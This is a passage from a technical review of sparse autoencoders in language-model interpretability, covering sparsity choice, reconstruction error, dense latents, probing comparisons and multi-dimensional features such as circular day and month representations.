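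At an L0 of 18, the SAE again learned mixtures of features, although many latents were still correct. When an SAE has more active latents than it needs, it can split a feature's contribution among several wrong directions, as the rotated latents did earlier. Training undid these mistakes more easily than those caused by too low an L0. Lowering L0 gradually from 20 to 11 still led to the correct features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

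These results weaken the usual way of comparing SAE designs. The comparisons of TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs described earlier rank designs by their error at a given L0. If that L0 is below the true one, a design that found exactly the right features would rank below one that didn't. The main toy tests were easier than real activations in one respect, because their features were perpendicular and fewer than the dimensions, so there was no superposition. The SAE failed at low L0 even without interference, which strengthens the case against setting L0 too low. But the tests give less assurance that the right L0 would be enough to find the features in a language model.

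### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for evidence of it in the dictionary. They measured the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions, which should be higher when latents contain parts of the same features. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap had a clear minimum on the Llama layer but stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 on the Gemma layer. In both models it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, where a simple classifier may use only a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude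 that most are too sparse.

Gao and colleagues had already seen signs that very sparse SAEs are not best by every measure. For each of 61 yes-or-no properties of text, they looked for the single latent in GPT-2 small that predicted it best. The predictions improved as k rose, then worsened, and were poor at k = 512. But simple descriptions based on token patterns fitted the latents better at low k. A latent that is easy to describe may therefore be a worse match for a property that people chose in advance.

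An L0 of 200 is only a rough guide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the optimum, and that it matched the benchmark less well at high L0. There may also be no single right L0 for a whole dictionary. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs performed better at high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. In the toy model, they reached nearly the correct L0 across a wide range of penalties.

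A higher L0 also makes a good reconstruction less informative, because with enough active terms even noise can be partly reconstructed. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and keeping only the 200 largest coordinates (by magnitude) of a Gaussian noise vector of that size explains about 40% of its variance.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing k and the dictionary size together by asking how briefly one can describe the activations. For each active latent, the description must state which one it is and how strong it is. Naming one of m latents takes log₂ m bits. If each coefficient takes B bits, the description length of an activation is at most about

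L0 × (B + log₂ m).

Lowering L0 at the same error usually requires a larger m, so the description has fewer entries, but each entry needs more bits to identify its feature. Among SAEs with the same error, one picks the SAE with the shortest description. The dictionary is sent only once, so with enough data it adds a negligible number of bits per activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately, because the shortest code might be unreadable.

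For the GPT-2 SAE in the table, with B = 7, the formula gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a dictionary with one direction for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives only about 2,006, with 1,999 bits to identify the direction and 7 for its strength, so the SAE's description is still the shortest of the three.

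But as they acknowledge, the comparison favours the SAE, which loses 7% of the variance while the other two codes are treated as exact. A fairer baseline is the theoretical minimum for describing 768 independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance with the same 7% error, which is 384 × log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,470 bits. The SAE uses 1,405 bits, only slightly fewer. That count includes about 300 unnecessary bits for the order in which the active latents are listed. Without them, the SAE uses about a quarter fewer bits than the Gaussian baseline. The difference would be smaller if the Gaussian numbers had the same unequal variances as the activations.

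Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs of different sizes with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with high L0 learned fragments of digits, while large dictionaries with low L0 learned shapes close to whole digits from the data set. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimising L0 alone would push the SAE towards learning a separate direction for every image.

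Minimizing L0, the average number of active latents, can favor a different SAE than minimizing description length. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently of each other. An SAE could add a third latent for "A and B together" and use the first two only when one feature occurs alone. That lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but it raises the average number of bits needed to state which latents are active from 0.938 to 0.954. The extra latent is therefore better by L0 and worse by description length.

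The result depends on the correlation. If A and B occur together 9% of the time, the extra latent shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.598 bits, so the method now selects it. If the activations were built from A and B, the shortest description would include a direction that is neither. Minimizing description length, like minimizing error, is therefore a different goal from recovering the original features, and it can fail to recover them when they are strongly correlated.

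Description length and the overlap measure can also favour different levels of sparsity. By the GPT-4 law, an SAE with 16.8 million latents at k = 32 has the same error as one with about 430,000 latents at k = 128. With 7 bits per coefficient, the first takes 992 bits per activation and the second about 3,300, so description length favours the sparser SAE. In the tests on Gemma and Llama, the overlap measure instead suggests an L0 of around 200, though these are other models and the dictionary size was fixed.

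Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that researchers can't use description length to choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size. The method compares only SAEs with nearly equal errors, and changing L0 at a fixed size changes the error. Researchers must also decide in advance how much error is acceptable, which affects the L0 the method selects.

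## What the sum leaves out, and whether the network needs it

The SAEs for larger language models in the previous section leave roughly 20 to 35% of the variance in the residual. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, list several possible reasons. The SAEs may be badly trained, or they may need more active latents per token. Part of the signal may be dense, so a sparse sum systematically misses it. Or the assumptions behind the sparse sum may be wrong. A larger dictionary would help with only some of these problems.

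### How predictable the residual is

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the residual from the activation with a linear formula. They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. They fitted the formulas on 150,000 of the remaining activations, which numbered about 247,000, and tested them on the rest.

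They first fitted a linear probe to predict the residual's squared length. They report that it explained between 70% and 95% of the variance, although accuracy was lower in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the first layers.

They then fitted a matrix B so that Bx came as close as possible to the residual itself. Bx explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, and the most for SAEs with small dictionaries and a low L0.

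We should expect some of the residual to be linearly predictable from x. Suppose an SAE reconstructs one part of x perfectly and misses another, independent part, which holds a share p of the variance. If both parts vary along the same directions in the same proportions, the best linear prediction of the missing part is p times x, with x measured from the average activation. This prediction explains a share p of the residual's variance, so for an SAE with an FVU of 0.3, 30% of the residual's variance would be predictable.

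In that case Bx would always point along x. It would also point along x if B only corrected for shrinkage, which is possible because the Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between Bx and x, so the SAEs must reconstruct some directions much worse than others.

### Absent features, linear error and non-linear error

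Engels and colleagues explain their results with a model in which x is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component. The dense component could be noise or anything else that doesn't fit into a few directions. An SAE with m latents imperfectly learns the m most common features. Its residual has three sources: features missing from the dictionary, the dense component, and *introduced error*, which is the difference between what the learned features contribute to x and what the SAE outputs for them.

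A linear map can recover a missing feature if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the others. If the dictionary lacks f_3, the missing term is a_3 f_3 = (f_3 · x) f_3, which is linear in x. Thresholds produce a nonlinear error. In the earlier JumpReLU example, where the threshold is about 0.45, the error equals the coefficient below the threshold and is zero above it. If the coefficient is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best straight line explains only about a quarter of the variance of this error.

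Engels and colleagues therefore measure the FVU that remains after adding Bx to the reconstruction, which they call the non-linear FVU. In the middle layers they studied most closely, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, but it fell somewhat in several other layers. It also fell when L0 rose.

Small and large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. As the dictionary grows, the linearly predictable part of a token's error shrinks, while the rest hardly changes.

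This splits the total FVU into three parts. *Absent features* account for the part that disappears as the dictionary grows and the FVU falls towards the scaling-law floor. *Linear error* is the part of the floor that Bx can predict, and *non-linear error* is the rest of the floor.

We can estimate the sizes of the linearly predictable and non-linear parts using the scaling law that Shi and colleagues quote for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues found that the two parts were about equal for an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. If the non-linear part then stays constant, the split is as follows.

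| Latents | Absent features | Linear error | Non-linear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.155 | 0.31 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.03 | 0.155 | 0.22 |

These figures combine two sources and are only a rough guide, but they suggest that about 70% of the larger SAE's error would be non-linear and that enlarging the dictionary again would gain little.

The accuracy of the split depends on how well the linear map finds features missing from the dictionary. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAE reconstructions, which are sums of known features. They removed some features from the dictionary, then added noise before the SAE to simulate a dense component and after it to simulate error introduced by the SAE. Their estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added.

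The method failed a test on synthetic data with random feature directions. The data had 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and some features were left out to imitate an SAE. Although the data had no dense component and no introduced error, the method found non-linear error, and it found the most when an intermediate number of features was missing. The earlier calculation predicts this. If the missing features hold a share p of the variance and overlap everything else equally, the best linear map leaves p(1 − p) of the total variance unexplained, which peaks at 25% when p is one half. So if the absent features in a language model overlap heavily with the learned ones, some of the supposed non-linear error is due to absent features.

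### Do the parts behave differently?

Engels and colleagues looked for other differences between the linearly predictable part of the error and the rest. One test again uses squared length, measuring how well a linear probe can predict it from the vector. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present with a fixed strength s_i, its squared length is the sum of s_i² over the active features, which the probe Σ s_i f_i predicts exactly. If the features are rare and their strengths vary uniformly between 0 and 1, a linear probe still explains about 94% of the variance. For Gaussian noise with mean zero, a linear probe explains none of the variance, because a noise vector and its negative are equally likely and have the same length.

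The squared length of the activations was almost perfectly predictable, which fits the sparse-sum model. The squared length of the non-linear part of the error was notably less predictable than that of the linear part. This suggests that the non-linear part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn.

The team also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from the layer 20 SAE with 16,000 latents. The FVU was 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the non-linear part, and automatic descriptions of the latents were about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The SAE trained on the non-linear part still explained 41% of the variance, so that part has some structure.

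The most important test of how the network's behaviour is affected replaced x with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts of its error. Each part restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. The part that a larger dictionary fails to capture therefore matters to the network about as much as any other error of the same size.

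If the non-linear error came mainly from the weak encoder, a better search for coefficients should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and found new coefficients with *gradient pursuit*, a greedy method related to matching pursuit. They used as many active latents per token as the SAE. The total FVU fell by only 3 to 5%, and the non-linear FVU barely changed. They suspect that the search mostly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage.

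The remaining possible causes are the directions and the limit on active latents. Even a perfect dictionary with a perfect search has to drop some features when more than k are present. Which ones it drops depends on which others are active, so the error is not a linear function of x. This would explain why the non-linear error falls when L0 rises but not when the dictionary grows.

Engels and colleagues had somewhat more success with information from elsewhere in the network. SAE outputs from the attention and feed-forward parts of layer 19, and from the layer before, predicted 4 to 14% of the non-linear error at layer 20. The layer 20 reconstruction itself predicted half of it, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because they calculate the non-linear error partly from that reconstruction.

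### Latents that are active on many tokens

Engels and colleagues assume in their model that an SAE cannot represent the dense component, but SAEs do learn some latents that are active much of the time. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Other researchers had suspected that such latents were training artifacts and had tried to remove them with an extra penalty.

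Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. When they removed this subspace from the activations and trained a second SAE on what was left, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, a new SAE still learned dense ones. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents either. So dense latents come from a particular part of activation space, and not just from how the SAE was trained.

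Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This is probably because coefficients cannot be negative, so a quantity such as how early or late a token comes in a sentence needs one latent for each sign. The pattern appeared in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in both Gemma and GPT-2.

Sun and colleagues found recognisable roles for some of the dense latents. In early layers, some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in". In the last layer, some raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a certain letter. Of the 114 letter latents they found there, 21 were dense. These were 20% of all dense latents in that SAE, which implies a total of about 105. Each dense latent is active on more than 10% of tokens,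 so on average more than ten of them are active per token.

Another group of latents lies mostly in directions that have little direct effect on the scores of the next tokens. These directions can still matter, because the network rescales each activation before it computes those scores. A larger component in one of these directions makes the other components smaller after rescaling, and the prediction less certain. For one pair of latents, removing their direction lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. The effect shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling factor fixed, which is evidence that the network uses the direction.

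The sparse sum assumes that each direction has a fixed meaning, and the middle layers contain a more troubling case where this may not hold. One pair of latents in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and used another language model to match each resulting text to a latent. For 11 of the best pairs, the second model rated 2 to 5% of texts unclear when given examples from the same context, and 53 to 80% when given examples from other contexts. The directions may work like registers that hold whichever topic is current, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each has a fixed, abstract meaning that nobody has recognised.

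They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and do not claim that all are meaningful. Some could be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Because dense latents are often active together, they may also span the right subspace without pointing along the true directions in it, as the rotated latents did in the section on learning the directions.

### Putting the reconstruction back

A reconstruction error can be large in activation space without harming the network's predictions, or small and still harm them. To measure the effect, researchers replace x with x̂ at one layer of the language model, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the *cross-entropy loss* with that of the unmodified model. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

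The most common summary is *loss recovered*,

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

L_original is the normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to all zeros. A score of 100% means that using the reconstruction did not change the loss.

The baseline can make the score misleadingly high. Setting the activation to zero in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output, destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far. If the normal loss is 2.5, the loss with zeros is 12.5 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.9, the score is 96%. But the increase of 0.4 from the normal loss means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by a third.

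Gao and colleagues propose a more informative scale, which is the amount of pretraining compute needed to produce a language model with the same loss. When they put their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures can describe the same result because loss falls very slowly with compute. Suppose replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss by 10, so the missing 1.8% is 0.18. Suppose also that training can reduce 1.5 of the model's loss, and that this part falls as compute to the power −0.05. Using a tenth of the compute then raises this part by 12%, which is also 0.18. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a difference of one or two percentage points near the top of the scale can be large.

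The conversion has limits. A model with a corrupted layer may not have the same abilities as a smaller model with the same average loss, because one might do slightly worse on everything and the other much worse on a few tasks. The conversion also describes only one SAE at one layer. Still, it gives a much better sense of what is missing than the 98.2% figure does.

Among similar SAEs, reconstruction error is a useful guide to how much each one raises the language model's loss. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two when they varied only dictionary size. But the relationship depended on the activation rule, with TopK SAEs raising the loss less than ReLU SAEs at the same reconstruction error. In some cases, it also failed to hold when they changed k after training.

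### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. He used *KL divergence* to measure how much each substitution changed the model's distribution over next tokens. The reconstructions changed it about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because they seemed to alter activations in the ways the network was most sensitive to.

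The random points were spread equally over all directions on average, unlike real activations. In the earlier example, the variances along successive directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 768 directions, the top 64 hold 66% of the variance, but an error spread evenly over all directions has only 8% of its squared length in those 64. The network may barely respond to most of that error.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found that evenly spread directions had much less effect on GPT-2 than random directions with the same covariance as real activations. They therefore considered the even spread a poor baseline. They did not test SAE errors, although later work sometimes cites them as having removed Gurnee's effect. They also reported that moving towards another real activation had more effect than moving towards a random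 one with matching covariance, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified the reason. A step from x towards another activation y has the direction y − x, so it partly subtracts x itself, which is especially damaging and which SAE errors don't necessarily do. Lee and Heimersheim replaced the baseline with the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or random ones with the right covariance, and then repeated Gurnee's comparison on about 2 million tokens.

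With these baselines, the KL divergence of the reconstruction was generally much closer to that of random errors. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values. But the agreement varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

Their result makes the harm done by SAE errors much less mysterious, but it doesn't reduce that harm. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is also a sum of features, some with negative coefficients. If an SAE misses or misestimates real features, we would expect its error to do as much harm as such a difference. The loss of capability that Gao and colleagues measured does not depend on the choice of random baseline.

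Lee and Heimersheim also tested the directions of SAE latents that were not active in the text. Pushing x along these directions changed the output more than evenly spread noise did, but the effect could be larger or smaller than that of the better baseline, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Sparser SAEs had more influential directions. A larger effect than that of evenly spread noise is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a learned feature.

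An experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel gives another way to compare reconstructions with real activations. They found that real activations sit on *plateaus*, meaning that rotating one in a random direction hardly changed the network's predictions until the angle reached about 40°. Random activations had no such plateaus. They suggest that the network may suppress small amounts of interference between features.

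If activations were simply sums of SAE features, an artificial sum should also have a plateau around it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built such sums in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. The sums lacked plateaus like those around real activations, though they behaved realistically in a test of sensitive directions. Either the sums omit something the network relies on, or they combine features in ways that don't occur in real text.

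### Which readouts survive

Many applications don't require running the rest of the network on the reconstruction. A monitoring system, for example, might only need to tell from an activation whether a user's request is harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe fitted to labelled examples, so the test is whether a probe fitted to the reconstruction would do as well as one fitted to the original activations.

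We can't tell from reconstruction error alone whether the network needs what the sum leaves out. Suppose two properties contribute equally to the variance, and one SAE loses the first while another loses the second. Both SAEs have the same error, but a probe for the first property works only on the second SAE's reconstructions. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error, L0 and average probe distortion, and still differ in which probes they preserve.

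Squared error also puts too much weight on strong directions if the goal is to read information from the activations. Dropping a direction with variance s adds s to the squared error. For probes with a standard penalty on large weights, Deshpande shows that the corresponding loss is (s/(s + c))², where c depends on the penalty. With c = 1, this loss is 0.98 for a direction with variance 100 and 0.64 for one with variance 4. The stronger direction is therefore only about 1.5 times as important for probes, compared with 25 times under squared error.

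Deshpande adds this kind of penalty to the training loss. For each batch, the method fits probes for random targets to both the activations and the reconstructions, then penalises differences between the probes' predictions. In three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and k = 32, the new loss reduced probe distortion by 10.6 to 11.4% without raising reconstruction error. The new SAEs did clearly better on about two thirds of random targets, while the ordinary ones did better on about 9%.

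The new reconstructions improved readouts but had mixed effects on other measures. On ordinary text, they brought GPT-2's predictions slightly closer to normal, with KL divergences 1 to 2.6% lower. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. On Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did slightly worse with the new SAE. The Pythia test covered a single pair of SAEs, and the GPT-2 results come from one layer, so the sizes of these effects could easily differ elsewhere. The results still show that a reconstruction can get better for fresh probes while getting worse for the network's later layers.

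### Are the coefficients useful for classification?

A probe can also use the SAE's coefficients instead of the reconstruction. The coefficients are functions of x, so they can't contain information that x lacks. But a useful property may appear in one or a few latents, which would make a good classifier easier to find when training examples are scarce or misleading.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and mostly did not find it. SAEs at first seemed promising for detecting spurious correlations and bad labels, and for probes that read several tokens at once, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. Probes on SAE latents did beat the baselines on some data sets. Some wins are unsurprising when comparing many methods, so they also combined methods into ensembles. Ensembles that included SAE probes did not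 consistently outperform ensembles of the baselines alone.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanied the paper, Kantamneni and Engels describe their new results as substantially more negative than their earlier ones. They repeatedly found promising gains for SAEs that disappeared when they worked harder on the baselines. This is a reason to be cautious about positive results elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues mention successes in removing bias from a classifier and in preventing a model from writing regular expressions, but point out that each study examines a single example and that the rigour of the comparisons varies.

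Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a more specific task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts of a different kind from those in the training data. Probes based on SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, although sparse features might have generalised better by ignoring accidental patterns in the training prompts. Linear probes also need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It shared the work as an informal update and did not think it suited to a paper.

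Both groups tested detection, where the researcher already knows what to look for and has labels for it. Ordinary probes are strongest in this setting. An SAE might still help discover a property that nobody thought to label, and Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot discount its value for other tasks. They also allow that future SAEs might help people understand and control networks even if current ones don't.

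## Structure that single directions describe badly

Part of the error described in the previous section barely shrinks as the dictionary grows. One possible cause is that some properties are not represented along a single direction. Each term in the sparse sum has a fixed direction and a strength, which suits a property that is either absent or present to some degree. The day of the week does not fit this form because it has seven values in a cycle, and none is a stronger version of another. A network could store such a property as a position on a circle, on a more complicated curve, or in a subspace with many dimensions.

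### The circle

Suppose a network stores the time of day as an angle, so that its contribution to x is a point on a circle of radius 1 in some plane. The dictionary has n evenly spaced directions in that plane, and coefficients can't be negative. If only one direction can be active, the error is largest halfway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of π/n from each. The best coefficient there is cos(π/n), which leaves a squared error of sin²(π/n).

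| Directions | Active at once | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 29% |
| 8 | 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 32 | 1 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses the triangle from the first section. Every point on the circle lies between two of the triangle's three directions, so a sum of those two with non-negative weights reconstructs it exactly. The sparse sum can therefore reconstruct a circle, but it must either split one property across many latents or activate an extra latent for each input.

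An L1 penalty favours representing the circle with many latents. If the two neighbouring directions reconstruct each point exactly, the average sum of their coefficients is tan(π/n)/(π/n). This is 1.65 for three directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.003 for 32. A penalty on the number of active latents also favours splitting when the dictionary has enough latents, because activating one of 32 incurs half the penalty of activating two of three and loses very little accuracy. In a TopK SAE, using a second latent for the circle leaves one fewer active latent for other features.

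The encoder makes splitting harder if the radius varies. Suppose each of 32 JumpReLU latents uses its own direction as its probe, with a threshold set so that a point of radius 1 activates only the nearest latent. At radius 1.1, as many as five latents activate together, which makes the reconstruction more than four times as long as it should be. At radius 0.99, none activate. Such narrow latents work only for a property whose strength hardly changes.

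### Days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for circles in real networks in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent of each other or never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes the resulting points formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the correct order.

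Engels, Michaud and colleagues tested whether networks use the angle, which a circular arrangement alone does not show. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They trained a probe to read a position on the circle from the activation at the day's name, moved the activation to the position of another day and ran the remaining layers. In early layers, changing only this circular part shifted the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. This supports the third claim in the first section, that later layers use the representation, at least for this kind of arithmetic.

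Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 9 latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years in the earlier GPT-2 SAE results. They also measured GPT-2's raw activations on such time words and found that 14 of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. So the words occupy a small part of activation space, but one larger than a single plane.

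### How many directions one property needs

Dalili and Mahdavi extend the circle to a feature that fills a q-dimensional subspace. Suppose at most k directions may be active for this feature, and every point at distance t from the origin must be reconstructed to within an error of ε. For k below q, they prove that the number of directions n satisfies

n ≥ C (t/ε)^((q − k)/k),

where C does not depend on ε. The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat subspace, and the points of the sphere within ε of it form a thin band. The band's area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(q − k). The number of bands is at most a constant times n^k, and together they must cover the sphere, so n^k must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(q − k).

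For a five-dimensional feature and an error of a tenth of t, the factor multiplying C is 10,000 with one active direction, 32 with two and 1.8 with four. If five directions can be active at once, a total of five is enough, or six if coefficients can't be negative. The very large numbers therefore apply only when an SAE can use very few active latents for the feature.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the compact solution is not optimal under L1 training. Suppose the dictionary has q perpendicular directions for the feature, and all q are active. With the penalty used earlier, shrinkage removes λ/2 from each coefficient, so the residual has length (λ/2)√q. A single direction aligned with the activation would leave a residual of length only λ/2. Adding a diagonal direction therefore lowers the loss for some activations.

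They argue that splitting continues until the gaps between directions are about λ/t wide. The circle calculation suggests that it never stops, because the sum of coefficients keeps falling as n grows. But the improvement becomes tiny, and in a real SAE other features would presumably soon make better use of the latents. The proof covers only an L1 penalty and a single feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere. It does not show that TopK training favors splitting features, although the shared limit on active latents can have a similar effect.

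In a synthetic test, Dalili and Mahdavi placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with 5% noise. Five standard types of SAE, each with 256 latents, spread each shape over tens to hundreds of similar latents. They propose giving each dictionary unit a small subspace instead of a single direction. The SAE keeps all the coefficients of the units with the largest outputs, and a penalty discourages units from using more dimensions than necessary.

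On GPT-2, with the same training data and number of tokens, this method explained 98.9% of the variance, compared with 99.3% for a TopK SAE. One group of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons. That is far fewer than 35 latents, but the group combines several properties that people would distinguish, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not establish what the positions inside it mean. An active group also has several coefficients, so it is a more complex description than one active latent.

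Splitting a common property can leave fewer latents for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*, where a *manifold* is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue. They treat training as a division of m latents among features. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), and its error falls as n^(−β) when it gets n latents. The total error is then lowest when the number of latents for feature i is proportional to

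i^(−(1 + α)/(1 + β)).

If β is larger than α, this declines slowly enough that the number of features learned grows in proportion to m. If β is smaller than α, most of the latents go to the common features, and the number of features learned grows only as m^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

With one active direction, β is 2 for a circle and 0.5 for a five-dimensional feature. If every feature had five dimensions and α were 1, an SAE with a million latents would learn only about 12,000 features and use more than a quarter of its latents on the most common one. But this result requires the error to keep falling as the SAE adds latents for a feature. If the SAE can activate five latents at once for the feature, six directions eliminate the error and more would not help. Michaud and colleagues discuss whether real SAEs are in the bad regime but do not settle the question.

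### Curvature across layers

If curved features make activations hard to reconstruct, larger dictionaries should help least at the layers where activations are most curved. Zaher and colleagues tested this with the Gemma SAEs and the layerwise scaling exponents described earlier. They estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of each layer's activations from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move locally. To estimate curvature, they fitted a flat subspace to the neighbours of each activation and measured how much more variance fell outside it when they widened the neighbourhood from 30 to 200 points.

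Error fell more slowly with dictionary size at the more curved layers. Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation in the exponent for this decline across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and 93% across the 42 layers of the 9B model. A formula fitted to one model predicted the second model's exponents almost as well as a formula fitted directly to the second model.

These percentages overstate the evidence, because both curvature and the exponent change smoothly with depth. A flexible curve based only on layer depth explained 99% of the variation in both models. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers and also excluded the layers next to each block from training. In the table, R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

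| Predictor | R², Gemma 2 2B | R², Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth, the best depth-only model | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

This is a better test, but it still favours geometry somewhat because the geometric formulas use measurements from the held-out layers, while the depth formulas have to extrapolate to them. When Zaher and colleagues first removed the trend with depth, geometry did not predict what remained, nor did depth once they had removed the geometric trend instead. Both models also come from the same family, and the caveat about unequal training budgets still applies. The results support a link between geometry and scaling but do not show that curvature causes the difference.

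To separate the possible causes, the team created 150 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions, varying intrinsic dimension and curvature independently. They trained TopK SAEs on each manifold, with k = 32 and dictionary sizes from 256 to 4,096 latents. Their main analysis used the 113 curved manifolds with seven or more intrinsic dimensions. Intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with dictionary size, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the largest SAE's error, at 51% compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

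They excluded lower-dimensional manifolds because 32 active latents can cover every direction in which those bend. A manifold with q intrinsic dimensions can curve into at most q(q + 1)/2 further directions. Including the intrinsic dimensions, the total is 27 for q = 6, which is within the limit of 32, and 35 for q = 7. Where the team could fit a floor in Gemma, the intrinsic dimension was roughly 15 to 26, so an SAE with k = 50 has far too few active latents to cover every possible direction of bending.

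The fitted floors provide weaker evidence. In each model, ranking three layers by their floors gave the same order as ranking them by dimension or by curvature. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so a match with one of these measures in both models would happen by chance about once in 36 tries. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

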